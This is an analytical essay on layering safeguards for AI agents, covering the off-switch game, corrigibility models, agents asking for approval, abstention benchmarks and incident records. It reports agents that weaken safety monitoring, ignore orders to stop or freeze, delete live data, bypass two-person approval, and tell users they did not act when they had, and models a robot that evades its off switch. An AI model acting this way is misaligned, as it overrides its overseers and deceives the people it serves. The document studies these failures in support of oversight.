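OpenAI's equivalent document, the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific about which safety work it leaves to others. OpenAI calls it "just one component of our overall safety strategy", but in an introduction meant mainly for human readers. The instructions tell models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A note explains that OpenAI automatically monitors use and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious harm.

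Other instructions limit how far a model may rely on its surroundings. It must act as if its actions have real effects, even if it is probably in a test or simulation. It should also avoid asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything. The Claude Code trial suggests this worry is sound.

Neither company's model can easily check which safeguards are present. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows" what safeguards exist outside the model. The same model might run in a bank that reviews every transfer or on a hobbyist's laptop with no backups, so a general statement that other safeguards exist could be true only of the bank.

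### Why an agent shouldn't act as the last defence

An agent that believes nobody else will stop a harm has a reason to refuse anything suspicious or to intervene on its own. Suppose that 100 of an agent's million users are planning a serious crime. The agent suspects 90 of them, but also 1% of the other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. Whether it reported everyone it suspected to the police or refused to help them, it would act against more than 100 innocent people for every criminal.

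An investigator who can look at a user's account history and make enquiries should do much better. This is a good reason to leave reporting crimes to people, but a weaker reason for the agent to take less care over its own job, such as checking whether a command will delete live data.

Suppose an agent, an automated monitor and a human reviewer each catch 90% of harmful actions, and their failures are independent. A harmful action gets past all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The table shows what happens if some of them catch only 60% because they rely on the others.

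| Safeguards that relax | Harmful actions that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.4% |
| Two | 1.6% |
| All three | 6.4% |

If all three safeguards relax, they miss 64 times as many harmful actions as they would if all stayed strict. They also do worse than two strict safeguards, which would miss 1%. Adding a third safeguard can therefore make a system less safe if it leads the others to relax.

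Relaxing a safeguard does have benefits. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a strict safeguard blocks 5% of the harmless ones while a relaxed safeguard blocks 1%.

| Safeguards that relax | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | about 143,000 |
| One | 0.4 | about 107,000 |
| All three | 6.4 | about 30,000 |

Relaxing only one safeguard spares people about 120,000 wrongly blocked actions for each extra harmful action that gets through. Relaxing all three spares them only about 18,000. Either tradeoff could be acceptable if the harm is a badly worded email, but even the first may not be if the harm is the permanent loss of a company's database.

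There is a reasonable case for letting an agent be a little less careful while the other safeguards stay strict. But the people responsible for those safeguards can make the same argument. The reviewer can relax because the agent is careful, and the monitor's designers can tolerate more misses because a person reviews the results. Someone who can see the whole system needs to decide which safeguard can be less strict, and then check that the others are still strict.

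### When safeguards miss the same things

These calculations also assume that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the three can detect. If each still catches 90% overall, testing them separately gives the same results as before. But together they miss about 5% of harmful actions, fifty times the figure we get by multiplying their individual miss rates. Adding more safeguards that can't detect these actions cannot bring the figure below 5%.

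In the Claude Code trial, testers did worse on the commands that the automated check had missed than on the rest. This is some evidence that people and the check have trouble with the same commands, so multiplying their miss rates would slightly overstate the combined protection.

Using AI to supervise AI may make this worse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which makes the oversight itself harder for people to verify. If an agent and its monitor come from the same model, they may well misunderstand a command in the same way. A monitor built on a different model might help, although models trained on similar data could still share mistakes.

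The consensus recommends defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, and adds that efforts to prevent harm are not enough by themselves. That is sensible, but the number of layers is a poor measure of safety, since one backup that the agent can't reach may protect better than three monitors that read the same log.

### What a safeguard must do to earn credit

Before crediting a safeguard against a harm, a developer or deployer should check four things. If any is missing, the safeguard should get no credit for that harm.

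An agent can count on a safeguard only if it is present and working in the current deployment. Uber's test car in Tempe came with Volvo's automatic braking, but Uber had switched it off. Similarly, an agent can't rely on a human reviewer just because its developer usually recommends one.

**The safeguard can detect this kind of harm.** A camera that watches a driver's eyes will not detect a stopped car ahead. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety tests before release may also miss dangerous capabilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

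**The safeguard doesn't rely on the agent's own account.** If an agent wrongly thinks it is deleting a test copy, it will probably say so in its summary, and a monitor that reads only the summary will approve the deletion. The monitor needs to see the command and check independently which database it would delete.

**A safeguard deserves more credit if the agent can't weaken it.** In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. An agent can weaken a safeguard without bad intentions. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups.

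Here is how the checks might work for a coding agent that could permanently destroy a company's data. The claimed figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Claimed risk reduction | Credit earned | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves each command | 10 times | 1.16 times | Based on the testers' catch rate in the Claude Code trial |
| A monitor reads the agent's summaries | 10 times | None | It relies on the agent's account |
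| Backups in the same cloud account | 100 times | None | The agent can delete them |
| Total | 10,000 times | 1.16 times | |

The company could improve this cheaply by moving the backups to a separate account that the agent has no permission to change. If regular tests show that staff can restore the data at least 99 times in 100, the company can credit the backups with hundredfold protection. The total then rises to about 116 times, nearly all of it from the backups, which work even if the user approves every prompt without reading it.

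## When the agent should act, ask or stop

Good backups limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but the agent still has to decide whether to take each risky action, ask a person first, or drop it. How safe it is to ask depends on how likely the person is to give the right answer.

### The off-switch game

Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a folder of old files. There is a 70% chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them would save the user four hours of work. There is a 30% chance that somebody does, and replacing them would take six hours. The agent doesn't know whether anyone needs the files, but the user does.

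*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, announce an action and wait, or act without giving the person a chance to intervene. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

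If the agent deletes the files straight away, it saves 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 hour on average. If it stops, it saves nothing. If it waits for a user who never makes mistakes, she allows the deletion when it helps and blocks it when it doesn't, so it saves 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours on average, which is 1.8 hours more than deleting straight away because she prevents the harmful deletions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a person who always chooses correctly than by acting or stopping on its own. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision gives it useful information, so it doesn't need a special rule about obedience.

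That reasoning holds only if the agent is uncertain whether its action is good for the user. If it were sure that nobody needed the files, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would lose something if the user might wrongly say no. The user's choice must also depend on what is good for her. If the off switch were triggered at random, the average result of waiting would fall somewhere between the results of acting and stopping, so waiting couldn't beat the better of the two.

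Real users make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not anyone needs the files, waiting saves

$$0.7 \times 4 \times (1 - e) - 0.3 \times 6 \times e = 2.8 - 4.6e$$

| User's error rate | Hours saved by waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | Wait |
| 10% | 2.34 | Wait |
| 39% | 1.01 | Wait or act (nearly equal) |
| 50% | 0.50 | Act |

So waiting beats acting as long as the user is wrong less than about 39% of the time.

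A single error rate doesn't distinguish a user who refuses too much from one who approves too much. Suppose a user blocks only 13.6% of harmful deletions, the catch rate in the Claude Code trial, but never blocks a harmless one. Waiting for her answer still saves about 1.24 hours, slightly more than acting without asking. If asking takes no time and the user never refuses a useful action, asking can't lead to a worse result than acting, however few harmful actions she blocks.

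Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is probably generous, since the Claude Code testers approved clearly dangerous commands. At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

### When the agent's numbers are wrong

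All these results assume that the agent has the right probabilities and values. People most need an off switch when it doesn't.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) start *Should Robots be Obedient?* with the case for disobedience. A robot that always follows orders repeats every mistake its owner makes. It can do better by working out what its owner wants from many orders, but only if it sometimes ignores one. If its model of the owner is accurate, this approach is never worse on average than blind obedience.

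The advantage can disappear when the model leaves out something the owner cares about. For example, a packing robot's model might include speed and cost but not breakages. When its owner orders it to slow down for a box of glasses, the robot can't find a reason for the order and treats it as a mistake. In simulations, robots with features missing from their models obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than blindly obedient ones.

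Milli and colleagues suggest a test of whether a robot can rely on its own model. The robot follows its first ten orders regardless of what the model recommends, and checks how often the model would have led it to do the same. If it rarely would have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

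The test won't catch every kind of error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can choose a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the gamble whatever the person orders, because it values both outcomes above 1. The error causes an average loss of 2.5 (10% × 50% × 50), more than the robot could ever gain.

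An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to comply. The robot treats an order to stop as evidence about what the person wants, but under its faulty values, stopping is the worse option whatever she wants. When Carey hard-codes the robot to shut down when told, the average result is positive, at 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the person is able to press the switch, it does, and the losses return.

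*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's safety objectives above its task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh an order to shut down. The safety objectives could still contain errors, but a short list is easier to check than a full account of everything a person might want.

### Why a poor overseer is a weak reason to act alone

In the file example, an agent that thinks its user is wrong 45% of the time would expect to save 1 hour by acting without asking and only 0.73 hours by waiting for an answer.

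Suppose the agent has underestimated the danger, and the true chance that somebody needs the files is 50%. Acting then loses an hour on average, while waiting for the same mediocre user loses a quarter of an hour. Skipping the question therefore loses 0.75 hours on average, whereas the agent expected it to gain 0.27.

These two errors tend to occur together. An agent that underestimates a danger will also count the person's correct refusals as mistakes, so its overseer will seem less competent as its own judgement gets worse. Carey's robot with the sign error would conclude that its owner was incompetent. An agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks would also do better in training if it rated its overseers as incompetent and didn't ask them.

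Even when the agent is right that its overseer is unreliable, it doesn't have to act alone. It could ask someone better qualified, ask the overseer a question they can answer more reliably, or stop. In the toddler example, the car's designers can see before the trip that a toddler is a bad supervisor and arrange for a remote adult to supervise instead. That is much safer than letting the car decide during the trip that its passenger is too immature to stop it.

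The off-switch game also treats two different kinds of acting alone as the same move. One is using permission the agent already has, such as when it deletes its own temporary files without asking. If the overseer is weak, that is a fair reason not to ask her about such things. The other is taking away someone else's power to correct the agent, by ignoring a refusal or disabling a stop button. The agent's opinion of its overseer shouldn't license this, because the overseer has that power for cases where the agent's opinions are wrong.

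### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have a good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In their example, the user knows which version of an operating system she has, and the agent knows which version its file-deletion code was written for. Each combination of versions is equally likely.

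| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks whether to run the code, without saying whether it is the older or newer kind, the user's best answer is yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. This gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

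But if the agent tells the user which version the code is for, she can approve only the matching code, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, Garber and colleagues show that an agent can always defer to a rational person if it can tell her everything it has observed. But giving the person only a little more information, or letting the two exchange brief messages, can make it optimal for the agent to defer less often. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty and happens only once.

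An approval prompt should include what the agent knows that is relevant to the decision. For example, "This script only works on version 2.0 and will crash version 1.0. Which do you have?" is a much better question than "Run the deletion script?"

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which asking carries a penalty. At every step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

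| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can change the outcome only in the bottom right cell. If the agent doesn't ask, she can't intervene, even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule so they could study what makes an agent ask when nobody can force it to.

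They then look for conditions under which an agent that gains from acting without asking can't harm the person by doing so. They assume that the value each side gets has a shared part, $\Phi$, and a private part, $U$, that depends only on what the other side does:

$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}}(\text{person's behaviour})$$
$$V_{\text{person}} = \Phi + U_{\text{person}}(\text{agent's behaviour})$$

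They also assume that the person's private part does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting, which they call the ask-burden assumption. This rules out a person who benefits from being asked in itself, perhaps because the questions keep her skills up.

When the agent stops asking in some situation, the person's behaviour stays the same, so the agent's private part doesn't change and any gain to the agent must come from $\Phi$. The person receives the same gain in $\Phi$, and by assumption her private part doesn't fall. So if the agent benefits from skipping the question, the person can't lose.

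For example, if the agent gains 0.3 by not asking, the person gains at least 0.3. If being asked gave her practice and skills worth 0.5, she would instead lose 0.2, and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give the agent and the person identical rewards, so that whatever benefits one obviously benefits the other. Somebody still has to write a reward that captures the person's interests, and Carey's sign error shows how badly that can go. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker version for imperfect rewards. If the two sides' values never differ by more than some amount, and the agent gains more than twice that amount by not asking, the person gains too.

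The researchers tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, and they then put lava in three places along it. The simulated person could recognize lava but didn't know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. The agent and the person learned together, with penalties of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

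The second simulation used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a set of test tasks for AI assistants with tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user says "Place my first trade on Binance" without saying what to buy or how much. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones.

The results show that an agent can learn where to ask, but provide almost no evidence of how much protection asking gives. In the ToolEmu tests, a language model, which doesn't get tired or bored, played the human and oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps. The simulation's rules also made asking plus oversight safe by definition. In the Claude Code trial, however, that combination let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

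### A question as a warning

In the Oversight Game, both sides have full information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private knowledge, using a warehouse robot as the main example.

The robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator can't see from the floor. The fast retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is broken, because the stack will then probably fall into the aisle. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem like this, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

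If the robot's human partner treats its question as routine, she will say yes. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that expects a yes has no reason to ask. It goes ahead with a retrieval that it knows is dangerous, even though both of them want to avoid an accident.

Now suppose that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this. She then infers from the question that something is wrong and stops the retrieval. The robot doesn't know whether she minds this hazard, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above about 12% (100/840).

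In Tong's model, the operator can also learn not to trust the robot by watching stacks fall over. It is better for the robot to start asking her questions, even though she will ignore the first, because she may take the next one more seriously.

The robot in this model can't explain why it is asking. A real robot could say "The bracket on this shelf is partly collapsed", which would make the problem much easier. But the operator would still have to read and believe the warning, which is less likely if nearly all of the robot's earlier questions were about harmless actions.

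### Permission doesn't make an action safe

Asking has a cost, and a weak overseer will catch only some of the harm. Take an action that is worth 1 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, with a 2% chance of going badly. Asking costs 0.05, and the person never refuses a harmless action. If she catches a fraction $c$ of the harmful ones, asking is worth

$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times (1 - c) \times 100 - 0.05 = 2c - 1.07$$

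| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act | −1.02 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% | −0.80 |
| Stop | 0 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 89% | +0.71 |

The two catch rates come from the testers and the automated check in the Claude Code trial. Asking is worth more than stopping only if the catch rate is above 53.5%. If the person also refuses 3% of harmless actions, the catch rate has to be above about 55%.

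Asking is better than acting even at a catch rate of 3%, so an agent that considers only those two options will ask, receive a yes and go ahead, when it should have dropped the action. After a yes from the typical tester, the chance of harm has fallen only from 2% to 1.7%, and going ahead is still worth about −0.75.

The best choice also depends on how likely the harm is:

| Chance of harm | Act | Ask (13.6% caught) | Ask (89% caught) | Best choice with the weak reviewer | Best choice with the strong one |
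|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Act | Act |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.89 | Ask | Ask |
| 2% | −1.02 | −0.80 | 0.71 | Stop | Ask |
| 10% | −9.10 | −7.79 | −0.25 | Stop | Stop |

With the strong reviewer, asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 0.06% and 7.9%. With the weak one, that range shrinks to between 0.37% and 1.1%. The agent should therefore ask a weak reviewer less often, but for most of the actions it no longer asks about, it should stop rather than act alone.

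These calculations use averages, which may be the wrong way to treat rare disasters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would consider them equally good. Most people are at least somewhat risk-averse, so an agent acting for them may need to give more weight to the worst outcomes than a plain average does.

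Even with the strong reviewer, about one action in 450 in the 2% example still ends in the loss of 100. A large company might accept that, but a start-up whose only database is at stake might not. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between agents that copy their user's attitude to risk and agents whose developers set or restrict it. Copying the user is reasonable when only the user stands to lose, but when other people could be harmed, the developer should set a limit on risk that the user can't relax.

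### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent can use this arithmetic only if it notices that a decision is risky and can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be wrong. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language-model agents are often bad at both.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. Their rule is that a model should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right falls below

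$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. (This assumes that the person always gives the right answer, so with a real overseer asking would be worth less.)

The researchers told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and found the accuracy at which it asked for help half the time. Even within the same family, this threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Some models tended to ask even when they were almost certain to be right. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated themselves in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change how often its agents ask without realizing it.

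The threshold was fairly easy to correct. When the researchers stated how bad an error would be and gave GPT-5-mini more time to reason, the share of its decisions that followed the rule rose from 65% to 87%. A small model that they trained to work through the calculation got essentially every decision right, including on a type of task it had not trained on. However, the prompt told that model how accurate it was. Without that figure, the model made numbers up and its score fell to about 84%.

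Agents also have to notice what they don't know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask questions of a language model playing a person, which answered only questions that targeted a missing fact.

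Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the facts. When it had to ask for them, it solved about 39%, the best result of the four models tested. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about 12%.

The drop partly reflects strict scoring, because an agent had to find every missing fact to pass. An agent that found each of four facts 80% of the time would pass only 41% of the tasks. But in the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing facts, and GPT-5.4 found only 23%. Models can learn to ask better questions. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to do this, it improved even on the kind of task it had not trained on.

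Asking more questions doesn't help much if they are about the wrong things. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some facts missing. The agents uncovered 39–52% of the missing facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that would not. Their questions were only slightly better targeted than if they had asked without considering the plan.

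*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but the other contains a small change that means it should refuse or ask. A pair counts as right only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets none right.

Each task the agents should have done was paired with an altered version where they should have held back. Across 17 models, the agents handled 81% of the original tasks but held back on only 59% of the altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. Newer models may do better, but models that could do the original task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version.

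The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when they only had to write a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In three cases, a model tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents acted and then told the user they had not, so a person who read only the final message would think nothing had happened.

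*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a question is most useful just before an irreversible step. Asking earlier may waste the person's time on a problem the agent could have solved itself, and asking afterwards is pointless. The flight-booking agents should have checked for a replacement seat first, which would have had no downside.

Given these results, developers shouldn't rely on a model's judgement to stop it before an irreversible step. Ordinary software can keep a list of commands that delete data or send money, and hold each one until a check is complete. The model's judgement is still useful for dangers that the list leaves out.

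In most of these experiments, the simulated person knew the missing fact and gave it whenever the agent asked the right question. That is realistic when the agent asks what the user wants, such as which account to pay from, but much less realistic when it asks whether a command is dangerous.

### Refusing an instruction

If a user orders an agent to do something that will probably cause serious harm, it makes little sense for the agent to ask her whether to go ahead, because she has already given permission.

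Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always complies is unsafe. They give the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross at a green light while a driver is running the red. The owner doesn't know about the driver and would want the robot to refuse. They add that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to override some refusals, because machines make mistakes too.

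| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The best-supported distinction is between danger to the user and danger to others. A surgeon or a mountaineer may choose to take a risk, but a worker next to an industrial robot has not agreed to the risks its operator takes.

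Other rows of the table are harder to defend. The owner of the robot guide dog is the one in danger, so under the table's rules he could order it into the road. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Slavkovik and colleagues say the user should have no choice in this case. A better rule would let users override a refusal only once they know what the danger is.

The row on ethics and law is too permissive. In one of the paper's examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The table's rules would let the user override that refusal by accepting liability, but that wouldn't help the people whose passwords get stolen. An action that harms others should count as a danger to others, whether or not it breaks a law.

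An agent can refuse harmful orders and still follow the advice to err on the side of obedience if it treats orders to act differently from orders to stop. If it declines to delete a database, the user can still delete it herself, and she loses only some time if the refusal was a mistake. But she has no remedy if the agent ignores an order to stop. A sensible default is therefore to let agents refuse to start something harmful, but require them to stop when told.

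That default needs exceptions because the sums above set the value of stopping at zero, and sometimes it is much lower. For example, a car that stops dead in a motorway lane can cause a crash.

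## What the agent should do when the person does not act

An agent will eventually need help from someone who is asleep, distracted or too late to act. Its designers have to decide in advance what it will do then, because there may be nobody to ask.

### What the incident records show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and dropped 255, for example because the product was not an agent or had caused no actual harm.

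Their definition of an agent is broad enough to cover chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of the incidents, a person took part in each thing the system did. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. Four of the twelve kinds of failure they identified concern what happens once something has gone wrong:

| Failure | Incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent in the lead |
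|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had consequences | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Somebody tried to stop the agent or bring in a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo the harm or put it right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row.

The second row covers 22% of the incidents in which the agent took the lead and about 1% of the others. Autonomy may well take away people's time to react, but these figures can't establish that because they count reported incidents and don't measure failure rates. Nobody knows how many times agents did the same work without trouble. Journalists are also more likely to write about a deleted database than a badly sorted folder, and an error that nobody noticed can't appear in the counts. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions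 from the sizes of the counts. Their search also missed roughly 230 relevant records, judging by the 23 they found when they checked 280 of those it had passed over.

The counts show that each of these four failures has happened repeatedly with both kinds of system, so a designer has to plan for all of them.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors, and labelled where each harm arose. Excluding seven incidents, 1,107 (58%) arose from the system's capabilities, 472 (25%) from its interaction with people and 315 (17%) from its wider effects on society. These figures are of limited help here because the 472 include more than cases in which a person failed to step in. In one, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to let them into other people's Instagram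 accounts. Company filings are also of limited help, since the companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

### Three ways for a person's help to fail

Individual cases are more informative than the totals. At PocketOS, an agent deleted live data in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to stop it. Wang and colleagues report that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment, and that its access token, issued for managing web domains, also allowed it to delete live data. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the loss.

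In the second case, a director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, start deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the founder had explicitly told it to change nothing. It then reported that it had done so "without permission".

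In two of these three cases, the person did act. One noticed the problem and gave the right order, the other gave it in advance, and the agent obeyed neither of them. As Wang and colleagues point out, a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against other requests. A freeze should take away the agent's permission to change the database, and a stop button should cut off its access, so that both work no matter how the model interprets the order.

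A speed limit would also have helped with the inbox. If the agent could delete at most ten emails a minute and its owner needed five minutes to reach her computer, she would have lost about 50. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage.

### Noticing that nobody is going to act

The simplest sign that a person won't help is a deadline that passes without an answer. The deadline has to depend on the fallback rather than on how long people usually take to answer, because the agent must stop waiting while it still has time to do something else. Suppose a server's disk will be full in 60 minutes and moving files to another disk takes 20. The agent can wait at most 40 minutes for an engineer's decision, even if the engineer usually takes an hour.

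It is better for an agent to find out whether it can reach someone before it needs their approval. An agent about to start a long overnight job can ask at six in the evening who will be reachable. If nobody will be, it can leave out the steps that need approval.

Another warning sign is an approval that comes too quickly. If people read about four words a second, an 80-word prompt takes 20 seconds, so a user who says "yes" after one second can't have reviewed it. Speed is only a rough signal, because a user may recognize a harmless command at a glance, and one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. The agent can ignore speed when a command is harmless, but before doing something irreversible it should treat an instant "yes" as no answer and ask for something that only a person who had read the prompt could supply, such as the name of the database it is about to delete.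 A developer could plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in the Claude Code trial, to find out how well speed predicts missed dangers.

An agent's action can also go through without anyone approving it. When an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule requiring two people to sign off on changes to live systems, and it took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues cite this as one of several ways a checkpoint can fail while still appearing to exist. An agent needs a record of who gave an approval before relying on it.

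The last sign is behaviour that the agent did not predict. For example, a worker walks towards the robot when she normally walks away, or a user says a database is only a test copy, but it contains an order a customer placed a minute ago. One surprise is often harmless, but it is evidence that the agent's picture of the person is wrong, and the agent may be relying on that picture for other things. A coding agent that finds the customer's order should check the user's other claims as well.

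### Widening the range of expected behaviour

Some robots respond to surprises by preparing for a wider range of human behaviour. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) describes research in which a safety filter adjusts the conditions it guards against according to the robot's uncertainty about the person. The filter can be less conservative while people behave as predicted.

In a simple version, the robot considers two explanations of a worker's movements: either she is following her usual pattern or she isn't. The chance that she steps towards the arm in any given second is 2% if she is and 25% if she isn't. The robot starts 95% confident in the usual pattern and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the probabilities of what she did under the two explanations.

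| What the robot has observed | Confidence in the usual pattern |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% |
| One step towards the arm | 60% |
| Two steps towards the arm | 11% |
| Then 19 seconds without another | 95% |

Two surprises are enough to destroy the robot's confidence, and rebuilding it takes 19 seconds without a surprise. This imbalance is sensible because too much caution only causes delay.

The robot becomes cautious only after the first surprise, which can be too late. In the earlier robot cell example, an arm moving at 1 m/s needed a gap of 0.55 metres if the worker stood still and 1.19 metres if she walked towards it. Suppose the arm is 0.8 metres away when she starts walking. Even if the robot instantly widens the range of behaviour it expects from her, it is already 0.39 metres too close. The safety filter theorem has the same limit. It covers only behaviour within the assumed range,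 and widening that range partway through a task can leave the agent in a state where no fallback works.

At 0.5 m/s, the arm would have needed only 0.79 metres and could have stopped in time. So the robot should base its speed and distance on the wider range from the start.

### Choosing a fallback

Once an agent notices that nobody is acting, the right response depends on how much time is left and whether doing nothing is safe.

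| Fallback | Suits a situation where | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down early | It is unclear whether anyone will act | One step does all the harm |
| Escalate the warning | The person is present but distracted | The person is asleep, or doesn't know what to do |
| Take over | Harm is close and the agent can detect it reliably | The agent reacts to a false alarm |
| Stop | The agent can reach a state that stays safe | Standing still is itself dangerous |
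| Hand to another person | There is time to explain the problem | The other person lacks information or authority |
| Treat silence as refusal | Delay does little harm | Something gets worse in the meantime |
| Do the reversible part first | The job can be split up | The agent misjudges what is reversible |
| Keep a way to undo | Somebody will notice the harm in time | The harm falls on people outside the system |

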